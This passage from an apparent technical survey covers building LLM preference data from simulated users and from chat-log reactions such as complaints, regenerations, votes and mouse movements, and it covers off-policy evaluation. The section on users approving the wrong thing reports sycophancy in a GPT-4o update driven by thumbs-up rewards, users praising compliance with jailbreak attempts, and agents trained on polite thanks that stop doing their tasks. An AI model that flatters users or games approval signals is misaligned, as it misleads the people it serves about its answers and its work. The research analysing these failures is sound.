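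Part of the first gap may be due to chance. If simulated customers complete a task 30% of the time, they will still fail it five times in a row in about 17% of cases, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably possible. Chance in task selection less plausibly explains the shortfall on the moderate tasks, although each level contains only three tasks.

The fit also varied between groups of speakers. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

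| Participants | Average gap from simulation (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, but across all ages it did differ significantly between speakers of the two American dialects. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the agent completed 52.1% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though only 22 people were in the second group. A developer who relied on the simulated customer would not have seen this disparity.

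Conversations with simulated customers failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, for example because of ambiguity or misunderstanding. Preference data built from simulated failures would therefore contain too few situations in which a good clarifying question could keep the conversation from failing.

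These participants were also playing a role, since they were following assigned instructions. Even so, the study shows that replacing a model with people can change the result considerably. The agent's success rate across all the retail tasks also varied from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer.

### Why a simulator can rank assistants well and still misjudge them

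Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or document writing and rated them. GPT-4o then simulated these users in new conversations, and a GPT-4o judge rated the assistants.

The researchers averaged each assistant's ratings by difficulty level for tutoring and by document type for documents, which gave 27 groups per task. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely simulated and human ratings agreed on the order of the groups, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Simulators with only basic information about the task reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding profiles of individual users raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with five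 to seven dollars for a human one.

Both studies can be right because Dou and colleagues measured whether simulated users rank several assistants in the same order as real users, while Seshadri and colleagues measured errors in the success rate of one agent. Suppose three assistants satisfy 30%, 40% and 50% of real users, and a simulator reports 60%, 70% and 80%. The order is correct, so the rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is 30 points too high.

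SimulatorArena also gave its simulators more help, in the form of profiles that GPT-4o had extracted from the conversations they were supposed to imitate. Each profile included what the person understood, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. A developer simulating a new user has no such conversation to draw on. Averaging into groups also helped, because individual experiences varied widely. When two people used the same assistant for the same document topic, they rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time.

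For preference data, ranking two responses correctly matters more than scoring each one accurately. If a simulator overstates the success of both by 30 points, the same response still wins. But the assistants in SimulatorArena ranged from small Phi-3 models to GPT-4o, while the two responses in a preference pair often come from one model and differ only slightly. A simulator that ranks such different assistants correctly may still fail to distinguish a useful question from an annoying one. If it is also more patient with questions than real users are, it will overrate the response that asks more of them, and the error won't cancel out.

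### Sounding human and being useful

Many measures of realism compare the wording of simulated and real messages. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) use three measures of vocabulary and three based on a judge model, and deliberately ignore whether the assistant completes the task. One of their experiments shows that a human-sounding message can be far from realistic.

In one study, Claude Sonnet 4 played real users in conversations about clarifying a search, working from either a full description of the user's goal and manner or just a short topic. A judge compared each simulated conversation with the real one and chose the user who sounded more human. The judge chose the simulator 62.0% of the time when it had the full description and 83.8% when it had only the topic. But with only the topic, the simulator strayed further from what the real user wanted, and its similarity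 to what that user had written fell from 0.213 to 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A perfect imitation would win only 50% of such comparisons, so a win rate of 83.8% means the judge favors a way of writing that real users don't match. When GPT-4o played the user in another of the datasets, its similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on which model judged it.

A simulator used for training must react differently to good and bad responses, as real users would. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of realism with the WildBench results. Simulators that matched real users in message length, meaning and when they ended the conversation generally produced better assistants. Matching users' capitalisation or average word length made no apparent difference. Role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, which is a serious flaw if the developer wants to learn when an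 assistant's questions drive people away.

A simulator whose reactions are realistic on average may still not distinguish between assistants. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) simulated users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of the researchers. In real conversations, 3.02% of the chatbot's messages had a fault, such as dismissing the user's feelings. The rate was 3.07% to 3.31% with fine-tuned simulators, but only 0.98% to 2.54% with prompted models, because the users they simulated were too compliant.

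But when Zhu and colleagues compared 14 versions of the chatbot, two of the three prompted models predicted which versions had more faults better than the fine-tuned simulator did. The correlation with real fault rates was 0.53 for the fine-tuned simulator, 0.56 for Kimi K2 and 0.63 for Llama 3.3.

They then improved the simulator with preference pairs built from its own messages. They trained a second model to tell simulated conversations from real ones. At selected points, the simulator wrote eight alternative user messages, and the second model identified which made the conversation look more real and which made it look less real. They used DPO to train the simulator to prefer the more realistic messages. The correlation rose to 0.82 after two rounds and was 0.78 after a third. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 14 chatbots, but the improvement suggests that simulators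 benefit from further training after they learn to imitate recorded messages.

### What a fine-tuned simulator cannot learn from old logs

A fine-tuned simulator learns how people responded to the assistants in its training data. The main simulator in the experiment by Suh and colleagues was trained on conversations with the older OpenAI models behind WildChat. If the assistants in a log rarely asked clarifying questions, the training data contains few examples of people answering, ignoring or resenting one. The simulator may then be least reliable for the responses that a developer wants it to evaluate. The test with later WildChat conversations is reassuring about newer assistants, but those conversations come from the same collection and also involve OpenAI's models.

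Training also moves the assistant's behaviour away from what is in the logs, so the simulator must respond to replies unlike any in its training data, and the assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns so that fewer errors build up, though this also leaves fewer turns for a clarifying question to prove useful. Another option is to retrain the simulator on new conversations with the updated assistant, but this requires real users again.

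A simulator's realism in general chat doesn't guarantee realism elsewhere. On job applications, the UserLM in Liu and colleagues' study failed to mention the clients and coworkers that real applicants talk about. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle in customer-service tests such as τ-bench because it has not learned to follow the long instructions that define the customer's situation.

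More real conversations from the setting being simulated would remedy all of these gaps. Zhu and colleagues trained their simulators on 10,000 to 160,000 real sessions with Ash. Other developers often simulate users because they lack such logs, so they have to rely on role-play, whose errors are hardest to detect when there are no real users to compare it with.

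## Building pairs from users' reactions in chat logs

Real chat logs often contain the user's reaction to a response, so the developer doesn't need to simulate one. Users thank the assistant, correct it, ask again or leave. Researchers call these signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction *implicit feedback*, because nobody asked for them. Both implicit feedback and explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, concern only the response that the assistant sent. To form a pair, the developer still has to find or write another response. The alternative is to train without one.

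### What each reaction can become

| Reaction | How developers use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | As a good or bad label for one response, or as an extra reward in training | Few users vote, and they vote for what pleases them |
| Praise or thanks | As a good label | Polite people also thank an assistant that failed |
| Complaint or correction | As a bad label, or as instructions for rewriting the response | The user may be adding a wish that the request didn't contain |
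| Rephrased request | As a bad label | The user may have moved on to a related question |
| Regenerating | As a pair, with the second response chosen | The user may only be curious |
| Leaving | Usually not at all | Satisfied users and users who gave up look the same |

Only the regenerate button produces two responses to the same conversation state. Suppose each response satisfies the user 60% of the time, independently, and people regenerate only after a bad one. The second response is then better in 60% of the pairs and equally bad in 40%. But if people regenerate out of curiosity, the second response is better 24% of the time and worse 24% of the time, so regenerating provides no information about which response is better. Retyping the request is a weaker substitute because the first response stays in the conversation, so the two responses follow different conversation states.

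Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It labeled 26.5% as retries of the same request with feedback, 4.8% as retries without feedback and 1.25% as praise. New requests made up 40.4%, and the remaining 27.1% opened a conversation. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

These figures rest on a broad definition of feedback. The prompt included the first request and the later message, but not the response in between, so a long conversation about one task can look to GPT-4o like a series of retries. In one message that counted as feedback, the user asked how different social classes in a fictional world would view wearing a hood, which may simply have been their next question.

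Detecting feedback is also difficult when the classifier sees the whole conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Two of the researchers agreed well (kappa 0.74). GPT-4o-mini found 58% of the messages they had labelled negative, but only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were. When it only had to distinguish feedback of any kind from other messages, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

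### KTO: learning from single responses

The simplest use of a reaction is to mark the response before it as good or bad. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on such labels directly. Like DPO, it measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}$$

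DPO compares this quantity for two responses. KTO compares it with a reference point *z*, which reflects how far the policy has drifted from the reference model in general. Leaving aside the weights that balance good and bad examples, the loss for one response is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big) & \text{if the response was good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - r)\big) & \text{if it was bad} \end{cases}$$

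Training therefore pushes good responses above the reference point and bad ones below it. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO can use every labelled response in a log, but it loses the cancellation that makes pairs so useful. In practice, all the examples in a training batch share one value of *z*, so nothing corrects for the state each response came from. In the opening section's example, a patient user received a direct answer worth 3 points and an angry user received a clarifying question worth −1, although asking was one point better in both states. If the patient user says thanks and the angry one complains, KTO wrongly makes the direct answer more likely in the first state and the question less likely in the second. Richemond and colleagues estimate a separate baseline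 for each state, which is meant to prevent this.

### RLHI: rewriting the response to meet the complaint

A complaint often describes the response that the user wanted. Jin and colleagues use it to write that response and complete the pair. They call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, or RLHI. They applied it to WildLlamaChat, the version of WildChat with replies by Llama 3.1 8B, as follows:

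1. Find the user messages that retry a request with feedback.
2. Have a model read the user's messages from all their conversations and list up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond. This list is the user's persona.
3. Show Llama its original response and the user's follow-up, and ask for a revision. The revision must not mention the feedback, and must not be much longer unless the user asked for more.
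4. Mark the revision as chosen and the original as rejected, both as responses to the conversation before the complaint.
5. Discard the pair if a reward model that knows the persona scores the revision below the original.
6. Discard it also if the original is short or scores very poorly, or if the two scores are more than one point apart.
7. Train with DPO, adding the persona to the prompt. The probabilities in the loss become π(*y* | *s*, *p*), where *p* is the persona.

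The revision in step 3 can use information that the assistant did not have. Suppose the assistant answers every question about the length of a football game with "ninety minutes". The 70% of users who mean association football leave satisfied and contribute no pairs. The other 30% reply that they meant American football, so each revision changes the answer to "sixty minutes". Sixty minutes is therefore the preferred answer in every pair, and a model trained on these pairs learns to assume American football, which is wrong for most users. A persona helps only if the user's history shows which sport they follow.

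The filters in step 6 would probably remove this pair. Jin and colleagues set these limits because short responses and large score gaps often come from unclear or ambiguous prompts. The filters prevent the false lesson, but they also remove many of the conversations that could teach a model to ask for clarification.

A second version of RLHI doesn't rely on users' complaints. Llama writes 64 responses to a request, the reward model scores them using the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. The table compares both versions with controls that lack the user's contribution. The first test uses real conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compares each response with ChatGPT's original, given a summary of what the user likes. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use standard prompts with no information about the user.

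| Training data | Test on real users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New responses written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Revisions that use the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Pairs from a reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Pairs from a reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

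Using the complaint added 5.7 points on the first test, but only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the other two. Most of the improvement over the untrained model also appeared when Llama never saw the complaint. The 5.7-point gain is still useful if the aim is to suit individual users. That gain was larger on opening requests (9.8 points) than on later messages (4.0 points), as one would expect if the model had learned to anticipate complaints.

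Ten people also judged 50 responses each and preferred the model trained on revisions to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained without complaints, so their judgements support the procedure as a whole but don't show whether using complaints helped.

Much of the gain comes from using a reward model to filter the revisions suggested by the log. Training on revisions raised the score on the first test by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. The variety of users also matters, as data from 1,268 people worked better than a similar amount from ten.

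RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but all the users in this experiment were the simulated ones described earlier, who point to the first wrong step in a solution. The published results compare RLHI with the untrained model, not with a model that rewrote the solutions without being told where the error was, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the feedback rather than from a second attempt.

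### Whether the complaint makes a better response

Liu and colleagues tested the use of complaints more directly and found much less benefit. They took 1,000 responses from each of two logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations), where GPT-4o-mini had classified the user's next message as negative. For each response, GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements, one from the user's request alone and one that also used the original response and the complaint. A reward model chose between the two replacements.

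| What the reward model saw | Replacement using the complaint wins, LMSYS | Replacement using the complaint wins, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the complaint | 48% | 44% |
| The request only | 19% | 9% |

The replacement that used the user's complaint won less than half the time even when the judge knew about the complaint, and it usually lost when the judge didn't. Part of that drop is natural. If a user asks for a plot and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", a judge who sees only the first message has no reason to reward the labels.

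The complaints also did not pick out especially weak responses, judging by the reward model's scores. With only the request as context, the reward model scored a new GPT-4o-mini answer above the logged response in 86% of the LMSYS cases with negative feedback and in 88% of randomly chosen cases. In WildChat, the figures were 90% and 88%. Many of these users may have been adding requirements rather than reporting faults, and some may not have been complaining at all, since the classifier was often wrong.

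Liu and colleagues then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. Except in the KTO runs, they trained the models to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to messages from 20,000 conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench uses longer and more detailed requests from real users. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
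|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged responses labelled by users' reactions (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral, which started from a very low level, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score (6.09 with LMSYS data) and lowered its WildBench score (to 21.3 with the same data). These results aren't directly comparable with the others, which used answers from a stronger model, while KTO used only what was in the log.

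Of the three kinds of GPT-4o-mini answers, those that used the user's complaint led to the best MT-Bench scores and the worst WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on them teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. This may improve its response to a short, vague question but worsen its response to a request that already states everything the user wants.

Several differences could explain why Jin and colleagues obtained better results:

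- **The judge.** In the test where complaints helped most, o3 knew the user's general preferences. On tests without that information, Jin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from complaints.
- **The control.** Both teams compared revisions with fresh answers, but Liu and colleagues used a stronger model than those in the logs. Its fresh answers were already a large improvement, and a revision that starts from a weak draft may keep some of its faults.
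- **The filter.** Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that scored below the original. The training data of Liu and colleagues had no such filter.
- **The training method.** Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate the new answers. When Jin and colleagues tried imitation, it worked less well than DPO, which also uses the rejected response.
- **The benchmark.** The WildBench requests are long and specific, so they leave less for a model to infer about the user.

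Because the studies differ in all these respects, they don't show which matters most. In all of them, though, a complaint is more useful for learning what one user wants than for improving the assistant's default response.

### Separating corrections from new wishes

A method called SLIFT tries to build this distinction into training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split each user message into separate points and sort them by comparing them with the original request:

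- A **fix** is something that every valid response to the request must satisfy, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had stated.
- A **refinement** is compatible with the request, but a response can be valid without it. An example is a wish for an analogy from the kitchen.
- A **null** point gives no reliable direction, for instance because it is ambiguous or asks for an unrelated poem.

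In WildFB, a dataset drawn from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as null. A method that treats every follow-up as a correction would therefore learn mostly from points that do not describe faults.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same model. A frozen copy of the model processes the logged response together with the fixes, and the first add-on learns to reproduce the copy's word probabilities without access to the fixes. This changes the assistant's default behaviour and needs no rewritten response or preference pair. The second add-on takes the request and the new default response, decides whether a refinement is worth making, and if so writes instructions for one revision.

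With Ministral 3 14B, the full method reached a 66.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The rate was 64.6% when the researchers trained the default behaviour on fixes and refinements together, and 64.3% when they discarded the refinements. These differences are small but consistent with the WildBench results, where adopting users' extra wishes as defaults seemed to do harm.

Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with simulated feedback. An annotating model judged whether the first feedback in each task was relevant, well founded, specific and actionable. Real feedback met all four criteria in 50.4% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for feedback from a simulated user. The gap remained after the researchers matched the types of task (54.0% and 96.7%). Methods that learn from feedback may therefore look better with simulated users than they would after deployment.

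### DRIFT: keeping the response that users disliked

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use complaints mainly to choose the rejected response, reasoning that dissatisfied users are easier to find than satisfied ones. In WildFeedback, a labelled version of WildChat, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% of about 89,000 conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Explicit feedback, such as votes, is probably rarer still. Wang and colleagues put the share of users who give it at 1–3%, but the figure comes from a software vendor's guide.

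DRIFT has four steps:

1. Train the model briefly on 491 pairs from conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with one response and satisfied with the next.
2. Take the responses that displeased users and mark them as rejected.
3. Have the current model write a new response to each, with the complaint in view and an instruction to improve. Mark it as chosen.
4. Train with DPO, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with the updated model.

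Nobody checks that the new response is better. The rejected responses stay the same while the chosen ones improve with the model. This is meant to keep the two from becoming too similar for the model to learn from. The table compares DRIFT with two other ways of pairing the data, using WildBench scores for Qwen2.5 models after two rounds.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
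| Untrained model | – | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| Logged, satisfied user (SPIN) | Current model | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Current model, with the complaint | Current model, without the complaint | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| Current model, with the complaint | Logged, dissatisfied user (DRIFT) | 51.1 | 57.6 |

These runs used about 4,000 examples each. With all 11,000 dissatisfied cases, DRIFT reached 51.7 and 58.3. The method in the third row uses the content of the complaint without the disliked response, and it hardly improved the smaller model. Wang and colleagues also found that DRIFT worked almost as well when the model did not see the complaint. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the disliked response.

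Users' dissatisfaction may not explain DRIFT's gains. The logged responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, so every DRIFT pair favours Qwen2.5's writing over ChatGPT's. The SPIN pairs favour ChatGPT's writing, and models trained on them became much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to SPIN's fixed set of chosen responses, but the difference between the source models would also explain both results. DRIFT worked about as well on UltraFeedback, raising the scores to 50.3 and 59.3, although the rejected responses there came from a range of models and no user had complained. To isolate the effect of dissatisfaction, a developer could replace the rejected responses with the same number of logged ChatGPT responses that had drawn no complaint.

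### Using one reaction to score new attempts

RLHI and DRIFT each get one pair from a reaction. Self-Rewarded Exploration uses it to judge several new attempts. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, designed it for agents that work with files and tools, where a user comments on one finished piece of work and then moves on:

1. Save the files and other starting conditions before the agent begins.
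2. Let the agent do the task once and collect the user's score and comment.
3. Restore the saved conditions and have the agent make seven more attempts, without showing it the feedback.
4. Give a frozen copy of the original model the task, the first attempt and the feedback. It writes a list of criteria that reflects what the user objected to.
5. Have the frozen model score each new attempt three times against the criteria, and keep the median.
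6. Train the agent to favour the attempts that scored above the group's average.

All seven attempts start from the same state, so an error that shifts all their scores equally cancels out, as it does in a preference pair. The average excludes the user's own score for the first attempt because the model tends to give higher scores than the user does, and mixing the two would distort the comparison.

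Scoring errors that differ between attempts do not cancel when the attempts are compared. If each error is at most ε, the attempt with the highest score is worse than the true best by at most 2ε. Tan and colleagues show that making extra attempts and selecting one by score improves the expected result when doing so raises the expected quality of the best attempt by more than 2ε.

The method raised the score of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, from 21.3 to 41.2 on new research tasks and from 40.2 to 46.8 on office tasks. Reinforcement learning on the first attempts alone reached 37.0 and 44.5, respectively. Criteria based on the feedback also worked better than criteria based only on the task description.

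But in a shorter test, the method beat the version without feedback even when 80% of the feedback was misleading. Tan and colleagues explain that the criteria also draw on the task and the first attempt. Some of the advantage may therefore come from seeing that attempt rather than from the user's opinion of it. The users were also simulated, and they scored the work against a hidden list of requirements, so their feedback was more careful than most real reactions.

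The equivalent for dialogue would be to write several new responses to the conversation as it stood before the complaint and score them against criteria drawn from the complaint. The best and worst would form a preference pair. As with RLHI, the criteria could still reward responses for using information that the assistant did not have at the time.

### What people do with the mouse and their eyes

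Most users give no feedback on a response, but they still scroll and read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while paid workers questioned two models side by side. The workers also stated which response they preferred. The researchers used 695 of these comparisons to train a classifier that predicts the preference from features such as reading time and how far the worker got through each response.

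| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the responses | 55% |
| All text, mouse and gaze features | 61% |
| The 50 most useful features | 64% |
| The same, without gaze | 63% |
| The same, without the mouse | 61% |

The 64% may be too high, because the researchers chose the 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the classifier. The 61% for all features avoids this problem. Mouse movements were most informative for long responses, which people had to scroll through.

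Chang and colleagues then used the classifiers' predictions as labels for DPO on eight small models. Labels from classifiers that used mouse data but no gaze data raised the average quality score by 0.35 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for labels based on text. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19. The workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. This may be because the classifiers' labels came with a degree of confidence, and doubtful pairs counted less in training.

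The method can't score a response that nobody has read, so users must still be shown both responses in each pair. The participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and judge each response, so they may have read more attentively than ordinary users. Outside a study, recording people's mouse or eye movements without clear consent would invade their privacy.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

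Even a sincere reaction that the developer reads correctly may reward bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they saw that users tended to praise the assistant for complying with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get round a model's safety training. Marking praised responses as good would teach a model to comply with such requests.

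In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the April 25 update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

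Some invented numbers show how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest response and 0.7 for a flattering one, while the reward from users' votes is 0.2 for the honest response and 0.6 for the flattering one. If votes count half as much as the main reward, the honest response scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. If they count equally, the flattering one scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2.

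*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they had the same weakness as the new reward, since users who enjoy flattery will approve of it in both.

OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and said each change may have played a part, so the explanation doesn't establish how much the votes contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

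In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models work on tasks by day and train each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the models shopped for simulated customers, and a second model judged each attempt from the customer's reaction. Some customers gave up politely, with remarks such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge counted these attempts as successes. Three of the five models trained with this judge stopped buying anything after the first night.

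An improved judge first asked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. When customers gave up or complained politely, it mistook this for success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five models scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models trained on the true outcomes. Clear verdicts were rare, so these models had only about two examples a day to learn from. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

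In a second experiment, the models worked in customer service, and the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. They often sincerely thanked the agent for work that had failed. The judge identified the thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The success rate of the larger models trained on customers' reactions fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Models trained on true outcomes also declined, to 13%, so mistaken thanks may not explain the whole fall. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the success rate was 35% after training on true outcomes and 2% after training on customers' reactions.

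Interpreting the customers' reactions more accurately would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that the work had failed. Kongsilp recommends learning from a reaction alone only when the user could check the result, and otherwise combining it with verified outcomes.

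## Estimating from logs how an unseen response would have fared

A log contains no reaction to a response that the assistant didn't send, but it may contain other users' reactions to similar responses in similar states. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these reactions to estimate the value of a new policy, meaning the average reaction users would have if that policy chose the responses. The logging policy chose all the recorded responses, so the developer has to correct for its tendency to choose some responses more often than others.

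### Weighting the records

Suppose a log contains 1,000 states. The request is clear in 800 of them and ambiguous, like the football question, in the other 200. In each state, the assistant either answered or asked a clarifying question, and we know whether the user was satisfied.

| Request | Answered | Satisfied | Asked | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 760 | 608 (80%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
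| Ambiguous | 40 | 12 (30%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| **All** | **800** | **620 (77.5%)** | **200** | **108 (54%)** |

The overall rates of 77.5% for answering and 54% for asking are misleading because the assistant mostly answered clear requests, which are easier to satisfy whether it answers or asks, and mostly asked about ambiguous ones.

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this imbalance. A response's propensity is the probability that the logging policy, $\pi_0$, would send it in that state. To estimate the value of a new policy π, we multiply each recorded reaction by the response's probability under the new policy, divide by its propensity, and take the average:

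$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\, Y_i$$

A logged response counts double if the new policy would send it twice as often as the assistant did, and it gets zero weight if the new policy would never send it. The assistant asked a question in 5% of clear states, so when we evaluate a policy of always asking, each of those 40 records represents 20 clear states. It asked in 80% of ambiguous states, so each of those records represents 1.25 ambiguous states.

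| New policy | Satisfied, clear | Satisfied, ambiguous | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 608 ÷ 0.95 = 640 | 12 ÷ 0.20 = 60 | 0.70 | 543 |
| Always ask | 28 ÷ 0.05 = 560 | 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 | 0.66 | 62 |
| Ask only when ambiguous | 608 ÷ 0.95 = 640 | 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100 | 0.74 | 916 |

The gap between always answering and always asking shrinks from 23.5 points to 4, and the best policy is to ask only when the request is ambiguous. The logging policy satisfied 728 of the 1,000 users, so the new policy would be a slight improvement.

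The last column shows how many equally weighted records would be about as informative as the weighted ones. The figure is only 62 for always asking because that estimate depends heavily on 40 records. If one more user in those 40 records had been satisfied, the estimate would have risen by two points.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant chose between answering and asking at random within each group. If it asked mainly about the hardest ambiguous requests, the estimate for asking is still too low. Using a separate propensity for each transcript corrects this. A developer who still has the old model can estimate each propensity by sampling many responses to the transcript and counting how many ask a question.

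### Adding a prediction

Another approach, the *direct method*, trains a model to predict users' reactions and averages its predictions for the responses the new policy would send. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with weighting, using people's rankings of one policy's responses to evaluate another policy. The direct method needs only samples from the new policy, but biased predictions can make its estimates badly wrong. Weighting needs no predictions, but its estimates vary widely when the two policies behave differently.

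The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. If $\hat m(s,a)$ is the predicted reaction to response *a* in state *s*, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat m(s_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat m(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

The first part is the direct method's prediction. The second corrects that prediction using the recorded reactions, by weighting the prediction errors instead of the reactions themselves.

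Suppose the prediction model ignores the state and predicts that any question satisfies 54% of users. The direct method then estimates a satisfaction rate of 0.54 for always asking. In clear states, the model predicts 21.6 satisfied users among the 40, but 28 were satisfied. The error of 6.4 has a weight of 20, which adds 128 users. In ambiguous states, the model predicts 86.4 satisfied users, but 80 were satisfied. This error has a weight of 1.25, which subtracts 8 users. The net correction is 120 users per 1,000, or 0.12, which raises the estimate to 0.66, the same as before.

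Accurate predictions can also make up for wrong propensities. If the model correctly predicts 70% and 50%, its errors add up to zero in each group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights. The estimator therefore works if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but it may not if both are wrong.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, extend the idea to preference pairs. They estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's response to one from the policy that wrote the dataset's responses. A preference model predicts the outcome of each comparison, and the recorded labels correct its average error. The estimate converges on the true probability if either the preference model or the estimate of the old policy is right. The preference model doesn't have to follow Bradley–Terry, so the method can handle circular preferences.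 The researchers cap the largest weights to keep training stable, which introduces some bias.

### Why weighting fails for whole texts

The example works because it has only two actions. If every distinct text counts as a separate action, its weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the new policy makes each token of a response just 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did. Over 200 tokens, the weight is

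$$1.1^{200} \approx 190{,}000{,}000$$

One such record would swamp the rest of the log. If the ratio were 1/1.1 instead, the record would count for almost nothing.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested weighting on 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena. They used logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B to evaluate the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version instructed to be unhelpful.

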